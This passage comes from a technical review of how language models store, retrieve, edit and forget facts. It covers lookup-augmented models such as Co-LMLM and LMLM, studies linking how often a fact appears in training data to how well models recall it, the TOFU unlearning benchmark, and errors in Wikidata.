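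Perplexity also fell. On 1,000 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, whose facts are mostly in the database but worded differently, Co-LMLM's dynamic perplexity was 10.5, compared with 14.0 for the plain model. The 10.5 excludes the loss on the fact markers, but Co-LMLM still had lower perplexity when the researchers added that loss as a worst case.

### From Wikipedia to the web

Wikipedia is an unusually good source of facts, so Feldman and colleagues also trained a Co-LMLM and a plain model on 90 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The extra text raised the plain model's TriviaQA score from 7.5 to 18.6 and Co-LMLM's from 31.4 to 36.9, so Co-LMLM's lead shrank from 23.9 to 18.3 points. On SimpleQA Verified, the plain model still scored only 1.3, compared with 21.7 for Co-LMLM. At least at this size, more text evidently partly replaces lookups on quiz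 questions, but hardly does so on obscure facts.

Both Co-LMLMs used a database of 240 million facts from Wikipedia for these accuracy tests. For perplexity, the researchers also built a database of 2.2 billion facts from both Wikipedia and the web pages. The larger database substantially reduced perplexity on held-out web pages, to below that of SmolLM2, a plain model of the same size trained on four trillion tokens. It slightly raised perplexity on Simple English Wikipedia. The result is encouraging because a database with nine times as many entries also creates many more chances to retrieve a wrong one.

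### Knowing when to look

Co-LMLM sometimes fails to look up a fact it needs, even though the fact is in its database. One PopQA question asks who wrote the screenplay of *Mary's Ankle*. The model wrote that the film was a 1920 American silent comedy and named the director, looking up each of these facts, but didn't name the screenwriter. When the researchers forced it to make a lookup before answering, it found the correct answer, Luther Reed.

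They tested this by adding a fact marker to the end of every question and letting the model write the query. The table shows the results for the version trained on web pages.

| Test | Plain model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with a forced lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 43.3 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1.3 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 59.3 |

The model trained on Wikipedia also did poorly on T-REx, and much of the reason is that it wasn't forced to look facts up. Its score rose from 47.4 to 53.0 when lookups were forced. Zhao and colleagues forced lookups on T-REx from the start, so their improvement of 6.1 points is better compared with the Wikipedia model's improvement of 6.7 points with forced lookups.

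Retrieving the wrong fact is a bigger problem on PopQA. In a random sample of 100 questions, the model made 45 errors, and in 32 of them it retrieved something wrong. For example, when asked who directed *The Photo*, it retrieved facts about a cinematographer and a photography magazine. It failed to look up the relevant fact in another 12, and it found the right answer but didn't use it in only one. Across all 1,399 questions, forcing a lookup corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 right ones wrong.

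### Against GPT-4o-mini and Claude

Feldman and colleagues point out that Co-LMLM's score of 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified is in line with GPT-4o-mini's on the public leaderboard and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Both of those models are vastly larger, but the comparison is uneven if they answered from memory, as they are meant to on this test. Haas and colleagues designed it to measure parametric knowledge, the facts a model can produce from its weights alone, and ran their own tests without tools. They report that scores become nearly perfect with tools such as web search. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* also gives results for GPT-4o-mini without browsing, on the original version of the test.

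Co-LMLM could look up 240 million facts from Wikipedia, and it scored 0.5 without them. Its result with them shows that a very small model can use a large database, but it doesn't show that the model stores as much knowledge as GPT-4o-mini. An ordinary SmolLM2 of about the same size scored 17.9 when the researchers gave it passages from Wikipedia.

Two features of the test make the comparison with Claude even harder to interpret. Feldman and colleagues score a model by the percentage of all questions it answers correctly, which penalises models for declining to answer. In Haas and colleagues' own tests, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 66% of the questions. It answered 12.5% of all questions correctly, but 36.9% of those it attempted. Haas and colleagues also favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered wrongly, which probably puts closely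 related models at a disadvantage.

### Facts without a graph

Co-LMLM keeps LMLM's annotated facts but drops the triples, so it can also look up facts that don't fit into them. It isn't clear how much of the improvement in accuracy comes from this looser format. Feldman and colleagues credit both the format and the use of hidden states as queries, but they tested only the hidden states separately. A model that was trained on the same annotated web pages but wrote its queries as questions scored 7.5 on SimpleQA Verified and 15.4 on TriviaQA, compared with Co-LMLM's 21.7 and 36.9, so the hidden states matter a great deal. Nobody has yet tried combining them with triples or QIDs, which would show whether a model has to give up the graph to get these results.

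Because Co-LMLM gives up the graph, its database has no relations that a program could follow from a game to its publisher. It holds only pieces of text, such as "21 May 1925", each with a vector and a reference to its source document.

Co-LMLM's queries are also no longer readable. When an LMLM makes a mistake, a person can read its query, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date), and check whether the query or the answer was at fault. With Co-LMLM, a person can see only the answer. The vectors are also specific to one model. Further training changes that model's hidden states, and the paper does not resolve how to keep the database usable afterwards.

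### Searching documents from the start

The more recent *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, November 2026) uses no database of facts. It inserts ordinary web-search queries into training text, followed by passages that a search program found in 134 million web documents. The resulting QueryLM models have up to 3.3 billion weights. As with LMLM, the loss includes the queries but not the search results.

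When QueryLM searched the same sources as Co-LMLM and LMLM, its average score over eight question sets, including TriviaQA and PopQA, matched Co-LMLM's and was slightly below LMLM's. QueryLM beat LMLM on six of the eight sets. The researchers suggest that LMLM's strong result on PopQA may be partly because PopQA's questions come from Wikidata triples, which resemble the entries in LMLM's database. With live web search, QueryLM beat both models.

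Ponkshe and colleagues also gave their plain models as much computation as QueryLM, which Zhao and colleagues had not done, and QueryLM still performed better. It remained better after both kinds of model were trained further on examples of searching. This suggests that learning to search early has a lasting benefit, although the advantage was greatest in the smaller models.

One of their experiments points to a possible weakness in how LMLM trains. They trained a variant in which the inserted passage was a summary of the training document itself, so it always contained the answer. On held-out documents, the variant had a perplexity of 5.03 when given such summaries, but 10.07 when given real search results. The standard QueryLM, which had trained on real and often imperfect results, had a perplexity of 7.78 with real search results. The variant also answered fewer questions correctly.

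LMLM also trains on perfect answers. Its perplexity rises much less, from 5.2 to 6.3, when it has to make real lookups, perhaps because a short fact is easier to retrieve cleanly than a useful passage. But including some failed lookups in its training text might teach it what to do when the database returns "unknown".

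## What do linked corpora show about how models learn facts?

Entity links can be useful even if the model isn't trained on them. Researchers who link a training corpus can count how often it mentions an entity or a pair of entities, and compare the counts with what the model recalls. Linking errors make these counts less accurate but don't affect the model.

### Documents about Dante and Florence

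Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used links in this way on some of the largest open corpora of the time in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They ran DBpedia Spotlight, a traditional entity linker, over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the English training data of BLOOM, a family of open models with up to 176 billion weights. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

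They then linked the questions and answers in TriviaQA and in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, to entities. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the entities are Dante and Florence. A training document counted as relevant if it mentioned both. This applies the assumption behind distant supervision to whole documents.

The largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had ten relevant documents in its training data, and over 55% of those that had 10,000. BLOOM's scores are now outdated, but later studies have found the same relationship between the number of relevant documents and accuracy in newer models.

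This correlation could have other explanations. One is that questions about rare facts are simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions are not harder to understand. Another is fame, since famous people appear in many documents and are therefore often mentioned alongside other things. The number of documents mentioning the question's entity, or the answer, did correlate with accuracy. But among questions with fewer than five documents mentioning both, neither number predicted accuracy.

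The counts are rough. The researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained the answer, another 27% had some useful information, and 40% were no help. The counts can still rank facts by frequency if the share of useless documents is similar for rare and common facts.

### Taking the documents away

To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a corpus of English web pages. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions from C4, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on those with few, which the original model mostly got wrong anyway. Both models answered the same questions, so if frequent facts were just easier, accuracy should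 not have fallen.

However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. A model weakened by less training would also lose accuracy mainly on questions the first model could answer. The researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of losing those documents from the effect of less training. A better control would be a model trained without a random 30% of the corpus.

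Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, included a control of this kind. They continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on Persian text, then tested it in Persian on 500 facts. For each fact, the model chose between the right answer and four similar wrong ones, so random guessing would score about 20%.

| Persian training text | Reduction in text | Accuracy |
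|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | none | 46.6% |
| Random sentences removed, none naming a tested subject or object | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Sentences naming both subject and object removed | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Sentences naming the subject removed | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced with neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0% |
| No Persian text at all | not applicable | 26.0% |

Removing random text made no real difference, while removing a similar amount of text about the subjects lowered accuracy by 14 points. This is strong evidence that the relevant sentences matter, although removing 8% can't show what removing 30% would do. Accuracy was even lower with the neutral replacements, which kept the subjects' names in the corpus without the facts, than with the names removed, so seeing a name often is evidently not enough for a model to learn the facts.

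In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unequal training by swapping documents instead of deleting them. They identified facts that early versions of the open OLMo 2 models (with one and seven billion weights) had just learned. They then returned to the previous checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and repeated that stretch of training with some documents replaced by others, nearly always of the same length.

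Replacing documents that named both the subject and the object of a target fact lowered accuracy on those facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that named either the subject or the object stopped the learning completely, though this changed 17% to 44% of the documents. Moving documents that named both to earlier in training made the model learn more of the facts early. Accuracy on other facts barely changed throughout, so the changes had not weakened the models in general.

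Co-occurrence therefore causes only some of the learning. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest the rest may come from earlier documents, which they left unchanged, or from chains of facts across several documents.

### What string counts get wrong

Both later studies searched for names as strings, which may explain part of what they could not remove. If a program deletes every sentence that names both Marie Curie and Warsaw, "She was born in Warsaw" stays in the corpus. Oji and colleagues suspect that their model learned facts this way, from subjects and objects in different sentences. Deleting every sentence with Curie's name probably works better because "she" then has nobody to refer to. A corpus with coreference links would let researchers find and remove the sentence about her birth directly.

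Aliases cause the opposite error. Wikidata's aliases for the city of Buffalo include "City of Light", a phrase that usually means Paris. A program that counts the alias would attribute many documents about France to Buffalo. In the LMEnt experiments, Gottesman and colleagues also found that string searches sometimes returned fewer than ten passages for very frequent entities and none for moderately frequent ones. Errors this large can cause a study comparing common and rare facts to misclassify a common fact as rare.

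Counting mentions of an entity by matching strings causes fewer errors when names are distinctive. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracks how often each of 215 countries and territories has appeared in a model's training data by each checkpoint, adding up variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States". This is reasonable for France but less so for Georgia or Jordan, because "Georgia" is also a US state and "Jordan" is also a personal name.

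Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, counted documents that mention both parts of a fact in 12 languages. They found that models sometimes recall facts that are rare in a language, mostly because the same facts are common in English. The counts for different languages can overlap. For example, "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so the French count includes English documents. They checked for this and found that it did not change their conclusions. A corpus linked to QIDs could combine an entity's counts across languages, but separating them by language would require a record of each document's language.

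The basic relationship between frequency and recall appears whether researchers count strings or links. Links matter more for detailed questions, such as whether a passage names a person or only calls him "he".

### Twelve models trained on Wikipedia

Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 models on LMEnt's Wikipedia text without its annotations. They trained four models at each of three sizes (170 million, 600 million and one billion weights), using one, two, four and six passes over the text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, so they could use LMEnt's index to look up the text about an entity that a model had been trained on by any checkpoint.

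The models completed PopQA questions rewritten as unfinished statements, such as "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network". The suite scored 7.4% overall and 66% on facts whose subject and answer often appear together. OLMo-1B, which had trained on far more text, scored 10.4% overall and also 66% on those common facts. So the small models are reasonable stand-ins for others of their size on common facts, though they are weaker on rare ones.

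Researchers had often used page views of an entity's Wikipedia article to estimate how well known the entity is. Gottesman and colleagues compared page views with counts from their index. The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy best, ahead of page views for either entity and the number of passages about just one of them.

The Wikipedia counts were also the best predictor for OLMo-2-1B, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, although all three were trained on much more than Wikipedia. This is less surprising given that facts that are common in one large corpus tend to be common in others. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, the rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

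These are correlations, and frequent facts have advantages besides repetition. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes experiments with invented facts in which models could answer questions about a fact only if their training text stated it in several different wordings. A fact in 1,000 passages usually has more wordings than one in five, so a raw count can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of varied wording. Frequent pairs may also have answers that are easy to guess. A model that always answers "United States" when asked to name a country would do well on many of them.

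Frequency seems to be reflected inside models, too. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026), a linear classifier used a model's internal activations to predict whether an entity had occurred in the model's training data. It scored above 90% for models with more than two billion weights. The classifier might partly be detecting unusual-looking names, so the result doesn't prove that models store information about which entities occurred in their training data.

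### Bigger models and rare facts

LMEnt trained models of different sizes on the same text, so its comparison of sizes is controlled and the effect of size is easier to isolate. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference below that. The comparison covers a narrow range of sizes, and one of the 12 models apparently failed to train properly. The smallest model scored 23.7% on SciQ, a science quiz with four options per question, after four passes over the training text, while the versions trained for two and six passes scored about 70%.

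In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of four designs on Wikipedia, four with around 200 million weights and four with around 400 million. For each fact, they counted the sentences that mention both of its parts. The larger model of the Llama design did better than the smaller one only on the rarer facts. It scored 32.7% on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, compared with 29.1% for the smaller model, and 85.4% on more frequent facts, compared with 88.7%.

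The two results conflict less than they seem. Christoph and colleagues' rarer group includes facts with several hundred matching sentences, which Gottesman and colleagues would call frequent. Their models also had little room to improve on the most common facts, where they already scored 79% to 89%. In addition, Christoph and colleagues had models choose from a list of answers, so a vague association could be enough, while LMEnt's models had to produce the answer. But the larger models also did better on facts with at most 128 matching sentences, so some disagreement remains.

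Christoph and colleagues describe how recall improves with frequency using a curve. If a fact occurs $x$ times, the probability of a correct answer is

$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here $L_0$ is the error that repetition cannot remove, $x_0$ sets the error on facts with no matches, and $\alpha$ measures how much a model gains from repetition. The best fit had $L_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = 0.88$, with $\alpha = 0.120$ for the larger Llama model. The curve gives this model a probability of 12% for facts with no matching sentence, 49% for those with 100, and 71% for those with 10,000. The probability rises less from 100 to 10,000 occurrences than from none to 100. The 12% may reflect guessing or facts that the string search missed. The researchers say that entity linking could make their counts more accurate.

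Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on rare questions. They fitted a straight line to BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its size, using Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The line fitted very well, and extending it to human accuracy gave a size of more than $10^{18}$ weights. The estimate extrapolates to over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model and assumes that nothing except size changes.

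### Learning and forgetting

Gottesman and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps during training. For the facts that came up in each interval, they counted one as learned if the model's answer went from wrong to right, and as forgotten if it went from right to wrong.

The model learned and forgot facts throughout training. It both learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages, and learned 8% of those that appeared in ten or fewer. The timing varied by type of fact. The model learned countries fastest between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and religions between 60,000 and 80,000.

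A higher forgetting rate for frequent facts does not necessarily mean that a model retains them less securely, because it can forget only what it already knows. Suppose it knows 60% of frequent facts and 5% of rare ones, and forgets a tenth of the known facts in each group. If the forgetting rate is a share of all the facts in a frequency interval, as it appears to be, it would be 6% for frequent facts and 0.5% for rare ones.

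Some of the changes may also be noise. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated exactly the same stretch of training, so they averaged over several runs. They attribute the differences to how the work was spread across chips. They also treated a fact as learned only if the model kept answering correctly at later checkpoints, to avoid counting lucky guesses. Gottesman and colleagues counted every change, including a lucky guess followed by a wrong answer.

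The LMEnt model learned the most in its last 20,000 steps, when updates to its weights were smallest. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, learned most English facts early. It recalled about 80% of them after 50,000 steps and improved little after that. The main difference is probably scale. OLMo-7B had trained on 209 billion tokens by step 50,000, whereas LMEnt's longest training run covered only 21.6 billion, including repeats. OLMo-7B reached 21.6 billion tokens after roughly 5,000 steps, when the correlation between frequency and recall was still weak. The correlation had risen to 0.95 by step 30,000. The end of LMEnt's training therefore corresponds to a very early stage for a model trained on a normal amount of text.

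### "Donald Trump" or "he"

LMEnt also records whether a passage refers to an entity by name ("Donald Trump"), description ("the 47th president") or pronoun. Gottesman and colleagues used this to study whether naming an entity helps a model learn facts about it. For each fact, they calculated the share of relevant training steps that included a passage naming both the subject and the answer.

For facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages, the share of explicit names was clearly higher when the model answered correctly. The difference was small for facts in 10 to 1,000 passages. There was no difference for the rarest facts, which always had explicit names.

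Again, this is a correlation. Passages that use full names may be more likely to state basic facts, while those that use "he" may be part of a story. Annotation errors could also contribute, since an indirect mention often gets its QID from coreference resolution, and a wrong link would add a passage unrelated to the fact. The researchers propose replacing indirect mentions with names and training again. That would test the effect directly, and a linked corpus makes it practical because a program can look up which name to insert.

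### Rome as the capital of France

People often give models new information in the prompt, but models don't always use it. Gottesman and colleagues tested this by putting false statements in prompts, such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". They counted the edit as successful if the model continued with "Rome". They used questions that at least one checkpoint had answered correctly and tested up to 50 false answers for each. Every false answer was of the right type and appeared with the subject somewhere in the training text.

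After 10,000 steps, 58% to 78% of the edits succeeded, depending on how often the entities appeared together. After about one pass over the text, the model had become much harder to edit where the subject and the true answer often appeared together. Surprisingly, it was also harder to edit where the subject and the false answer often appeared together. The model may already connect Rome with France, for example, in some other way that competes with the new statement.

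The researchers controlled the prompts but not how often the training text paired the entities, so the frequency result is still a correlation. A simpler possible explanation is that the checkpoint under test may not have been able to answer the question, since a question qualified if any checkpoint had answered it correctly. This is more likely for rare facts, and a model that can't recall the capital of France has no stored answer to override and can just copy "Rome" from the prompt.

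The same problem affects a related result. Edits to the final model succeeded more often on facts where its answers had switched between right and wrong during training, with the odds of success about 1.7 times as high for each additional switch. These may be facts the model has learned only weakly, or ones the final checkpoint happens to get wrong. Repeating the test only on facts that the final model answers correctly without the false statement would help distinguish these explanations.

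## Do the links help to correct, delete and check a model's facts?

A false statement in a prompt changes a model's answers only while the prompt contains it. The people who run a model may need to correct a fact permanently, delete one at someone's request, or find out where a wrong answer came from. These tasks are difficult with a plain model because it spreads each fact over many weights that also serve other purposes. If a model reads its facts from a graph or database, people can inspect or edit the entries instead. A model that is easy to correct can still make many mistakes.

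### Barack Obama, born in 2013

*Barack's Wife Hillary* describes an edit to the graph used by KGLM, the model that picks a fact before it writes a word. When the graph held Barack Obama's true birth date, 4 August 1961, KGLM's three most likely tokens after "Barack Obama was born on" were "August", "4" and "1961". After the researchers changed the date in the graph to 21 March 2013, the top three were "March", "21" and "2013".

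The absurd date makes this a better test than a realistic date would have. No training article could have taught KGLM that Obama was born in 2013, so the new answer must have come from the graph. But the test covers only one fact in one sentence, and KGLM handles birth dates well. It got no capitals right in the fact-completion test, so editing India's capital in the graph would probably not have changed its answer.

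A proper test would edit many facts and measure how often the answers change, as Gottesman and colleagues did with false statements in prompts. It would also vary the wording and check that unrelated answers stay the same. Another difficulty is that editing one triple doesn't update related ones. The start of Obama's presidency is a separate triple, so after this edit to his birth date, KGLM could write that he was born in 2013 and took office in 2009.

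### Two hundred invented authors

Researchers have tested deletion, which they call unlearning, more thoroughly. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget them. Real people make poor test cases because nobody knows everything a model has read about them, so the researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. In a first trial, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and often used words like "whispers" and "shadows" in their book titles, so the researchers supplied varied birthplaces, birth years, genres and title words.

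A model first trains on all 4,000 questions and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. It should end up behaving like a "retain model", which trained only on the other authors. A model that refused every question would also score low on the forgotten ones, so a low score there isn't enough.

TOFU instead compares how likely a model finds right and wrong answers. For a question $q$, the truth ratio is

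$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where $\tilde{a}$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, the $\hat{a}_i$ are five similar but wrong answers, and the exponents adjust for length in tokens. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the right one gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. A model that has never read about the author should usually have a higher ratio, since it has less reason to prefer the right answer.

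A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios on the forgotten questions with the retain model's. It measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_r \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{retain}}(r) \right|$$

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats a value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. This is a lenient standard, because failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none. With two authors to forget, the test has only 40 questions and could miss a sizeable difference.

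The other half of the evaluation, model utility, combines three measures of answer quality on questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. A method has to do well on both halves, so *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) ranks configurations by the harmonic mean of model utility and forget quality, which is low if either score is low. For example, a utility of 0.9 and a forget quality of 0.1 give 0.18.

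### Deleting the entries

Zhao and colleagues tested whether an LMLM, which looks up facts in a database, can forget ten TOFU authors when their entries are deleted. They briefly trained a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on annotated Wikipedia text to teach it to make lookups. They used GPT-4o to annotate the TOFU questions and answers, which supplied the database entries and the text for the next round of training.

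After the deletion, forget quality was above 0.05 and utility had not fallen, with no further training needed. The researchers compared this with NPO, the method introduced in *Negative Preference Optimization*, which trains a model to avoid the unwanted answers. NPO reduced utility and damaged the model's knowledge of authors it was supposed to remember.

Feldman and colleagues got the same result with Co-LMLM, which uses hidden states as queries. They added the invented biographies to its Wikipedia database and then deleted the entries for ten authors. NPO again reduced the utility of an ordinary SmolLM2 of the same size.

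Zhao and colleagues warn that likelihood-based scores for LMLM and NPO are not directly comparable, because they score LMLM on annotated answers and leave out the facts that the database returns. These scores include forget quality and two of the three measures of utility. The third measure of utility, ROUGE, counts words shared with the reference answer and is comparable. LMLM also scores higher on it for the authors that the models should remember.

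TOFU is close to an ideal case for deletion because each author's facts appear only in that author's 20 questions and answers. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the database contains all of these facts, so they knew exactly which entries to delete.

### What deletion can miss

Some facts may remain in the weights. Even without its database, the largest LMLM completed many of the T-REx statements. It may have guessed some answers, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove all factual knowledge. Any fact the annotator overlooks goes through ordinary training, so deleting a database entry doesn't affect it. In a quality check, Feldman and colleagues also found that about 2% of the annotations had a question that gave away a fact, which they say can put that fact into the weights.

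Other entries may repeat the fact, because Co-LMLM's database has one entry for every marked span. Napoleon's date of birth could have many entries from different articles. The text stored in such an entry may be only "August 15, 1769", so a search for "Napoleon" would not find it. Someone could go through the source documents or ask the model many differently worded questions, but either method might miss a few entries. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) points out that knowledge can survive in paraphrases, aliases and equivalent descriptions after the direct statements are gone. QIDs would make the search much easier because a program could list every entry linked to Napoleon, but the list would omit any that the linker had assigned to someone else.

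A model may also be able to infer the fact. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the invented triple (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). Deleting it achieves little if another triple names Camila Flores as Wyatt Ross's mother. In general, let $K$ be all the known facts, $U$ the deleted ones, and $\Omega(K \setminus U, \mathcal{R})$ everything that follows from the rest under a set of rules $\mathcal{R}$. A fact $f$ is gone only if

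$$f \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, \mathcal{R})$$

If two facts together imply a third, deleting either of the two breaks that inference, but someone has to choose which harmless fact to delete.

Knowledge graphs help researchers test for such leaks. *GONE* (2026) follows a graph's relations to build chains of two or three facts that lead to the deleted one. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) uses Wikidata to suggest related triples, checks which of them the model still accepts with confidence, and has a powerful language model or a human expert try to infer the deleted fact from those. The TOFU experiments with LMLM and Co-LMLM did not include such a test. A program could at least search an LMLM's triples for these chains, which is harder with Co-LMLM's separate pieces of text.

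Deletion can also lead to false answers. Both models retrieve the closest entry above a similarity threshold, so a question about a deleted person could return a fact about somebody else. This might still pass as successful forgetting on TOFU, since a retain model whose database lacks the same entries could give the same false answer.

### A record of each lookup

An LMLM's output includes its database queries and the answers it received, so an auditor can tell what came from the database and what the model supplied itself. The table shows parts of a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, written by an LMLM with 176 million weights and taken from Zhao and colleagues' examples.

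| Words in the biography | Relation looked up | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| "June 17, 2019", the date of his debut | Debut Date | June 17, 2019 |
| "Uruguay", his opponent | Debut Opponent | Uruguay |
| "July 30, 2015", when his club announced his arrival | Joined Club | Kawasaki Frontale |
| "August 2016", when he moved to Groningen | Moved To | Groningen |
| "left the club at the end of the year" | none | none |

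The database supports the first two details. For the next two, the model looked up a club when it needed a date, so it must have produced the dates itself. It made no lookup for the last. A reader who saw only the finished biography would have no reason to trust one of these details more than another.

The record doesn't establish that an entry is true. A larger LMLM retrieved the same debut date from the same database but named Chile rather than Uruguay as Itakura's opponent. An auditor can see that "Uruguay" came from the database and "Chile" did not, but still needs another source to find out whom he played. Co-LMLM makes this easier because each of its entries refers to its source document.

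Errors in the database tend to pass into the answer, because the model trains only on correct lookups and is not trained to reject wrong ones. An error can come from the source document, the annotation or the matching of query to entry. If the entry itself is wrong, it can affect every answer that uses it, though correcting it once should fix them all.

### Wrong, outdated and missing facts in Wikidata

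Models that read a public knowledge graph depend on its editors. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) reports that Wikidata has over 120 million entities and a fairly loose editorial policy. In the domains it examines, some items are wrongly classified and some categories are placed under others that are too general. These errors matter for methods that rely on an entity's type, such as training a model to spot names that a program has swapped for others of the same type. *SQuIREL* (2026) lists duplicate entities among the known signs of low quality. If one person has two QIDs, an index of a linked corpus may split that person's mentions between them.

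Facts can also go out of date, for example when a company moves its headquarters. *WiDiff* (2026) explains that each Wikidata statement has a rank (normal, preferred or deprecated), so editors can keep a former value while marking the current one as preferred. A program that copies only the subject, relation and object loses the rank, so an old headquarters looks as valid as the new one. Ranks don't help if nobody has entered the move. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, attributes inaccurate content to human error, low activity in some languages and failure to update old information.

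Missing facts are harder to count because there is no complete list to compare with. The tool Recoin estimates which properties an item lacks. *Filling in the Blanks?* also cites a finding that less than 22% of Wikidata items (presumably items about people) represent women. The figure alone doesn't distinguish omissions by Wikidata's editors from gaps in their sources. A missing fact can be as harmful to a model as a wrong one. For instance, when Freebase had no place of death for Louise Allbritton, the NKLM supplied a false one.

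### Training without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, removed names from the training text instead of linking them, so that models would learn fewer facts and rely more on the documents they receive. A program replaces the names of people, places, organisations, works and other entities with placeholders but keeps dates and numbers. For example, "Barack Obama was born in" might become "PERSON74 was born in".

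The same name gets the same placeholder throughout a document, but the numbering restarts with each document. A model can therefore follow PERSON74 through one article but can't combine information about him from different articles. A linked corpus makes this possible because a QID identifies the same person in every document.

The removal is incomplete. The researchers checked 50 documents by hand and estimate that the name tagger finds 87% of the mentions. Some descriptions that identify a person also stay in the text, such as "the 44th President of the world's most powerful country".

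For each knowledgeless model (KLLM), the researchers trained a plain model of the same design on the original text. The main comparison used models with 1.7 billion weights, trained on ten billion tokens of text. Without documents to read, the plain model answered 27.3% of the LAMA questions correctly and the KLLM answered 2.1%, a score the researchers describe as near-random.

Part of this collapse comes from the test itself, because the questions also contained placeholders, and a question about where PERSON74 was born can't be answered without further information. But for a smaller training run, the paper gives the same average closed-book accuracy, 2.9%, whether the questions contained placeholders or real names. If the two figures were measured separately, the knowledge really is missing. A linear classifier could still identify entities from a KLLM's internal activations 52.1% of the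 time, compared with 78.4% for a plain model, so some information about them evidently remained.

Removing names later in training is much less effective. Further training of a plain model on text with placeholders lowered its closed-book accuracy only from 34.1% to 28.5%.

### Better use of retrieved text

When both models received five Wikipedia passages from a keyword search, the KLLM did better than the plain model, with an F1 of 44.9 on Natural Questions compared with 35.7. It also declined to answer more often, in 19% of cases compared with 11%. Declining is better only if the answer would have been wrong, and a further experiment suggests that it often would have been. When the models could choose whether to search, the KLLM searched for 56% of the questions and the plain model for 41%. The KLLM gave unsupported answers to 13.2% of the questions, compared with 21.5% for the plain model.

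The KLLM's confidence was also a better guide to its accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups $N$ answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. If a model is 80% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap is 0.1. The researchers used the probability of an answer's first token as the model's confidence.

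To check whether any disturbance of the training text would have the same effect, they also trained models on text altered in other ways.

| Training text | Natural Questions with retrieved passages, F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.7 | 0.115 |
| Random tokens hidden | 36.9 | 0.109 |
| Longer spans hidden | 37.5 | 0.107 |
| Names replaced with random names of the same type | 38.1 | 0.104 |
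| Names replaced with placeholders | 44.9 | 0.083 |

General noise therefore explains little of the gain. The KLLM may do better because it has fewer facts to fall back on, but the controls don't rule out an effect of the answer format. The KLLM can copy a placeholder from the passage as a single token, whereas a plain model may have to write out a long name. Much of LUKE's gain on names also came from representing each name with one entity token. Fine-tuning and testing a plain model on text with placeholders would help to separate the two explanations.

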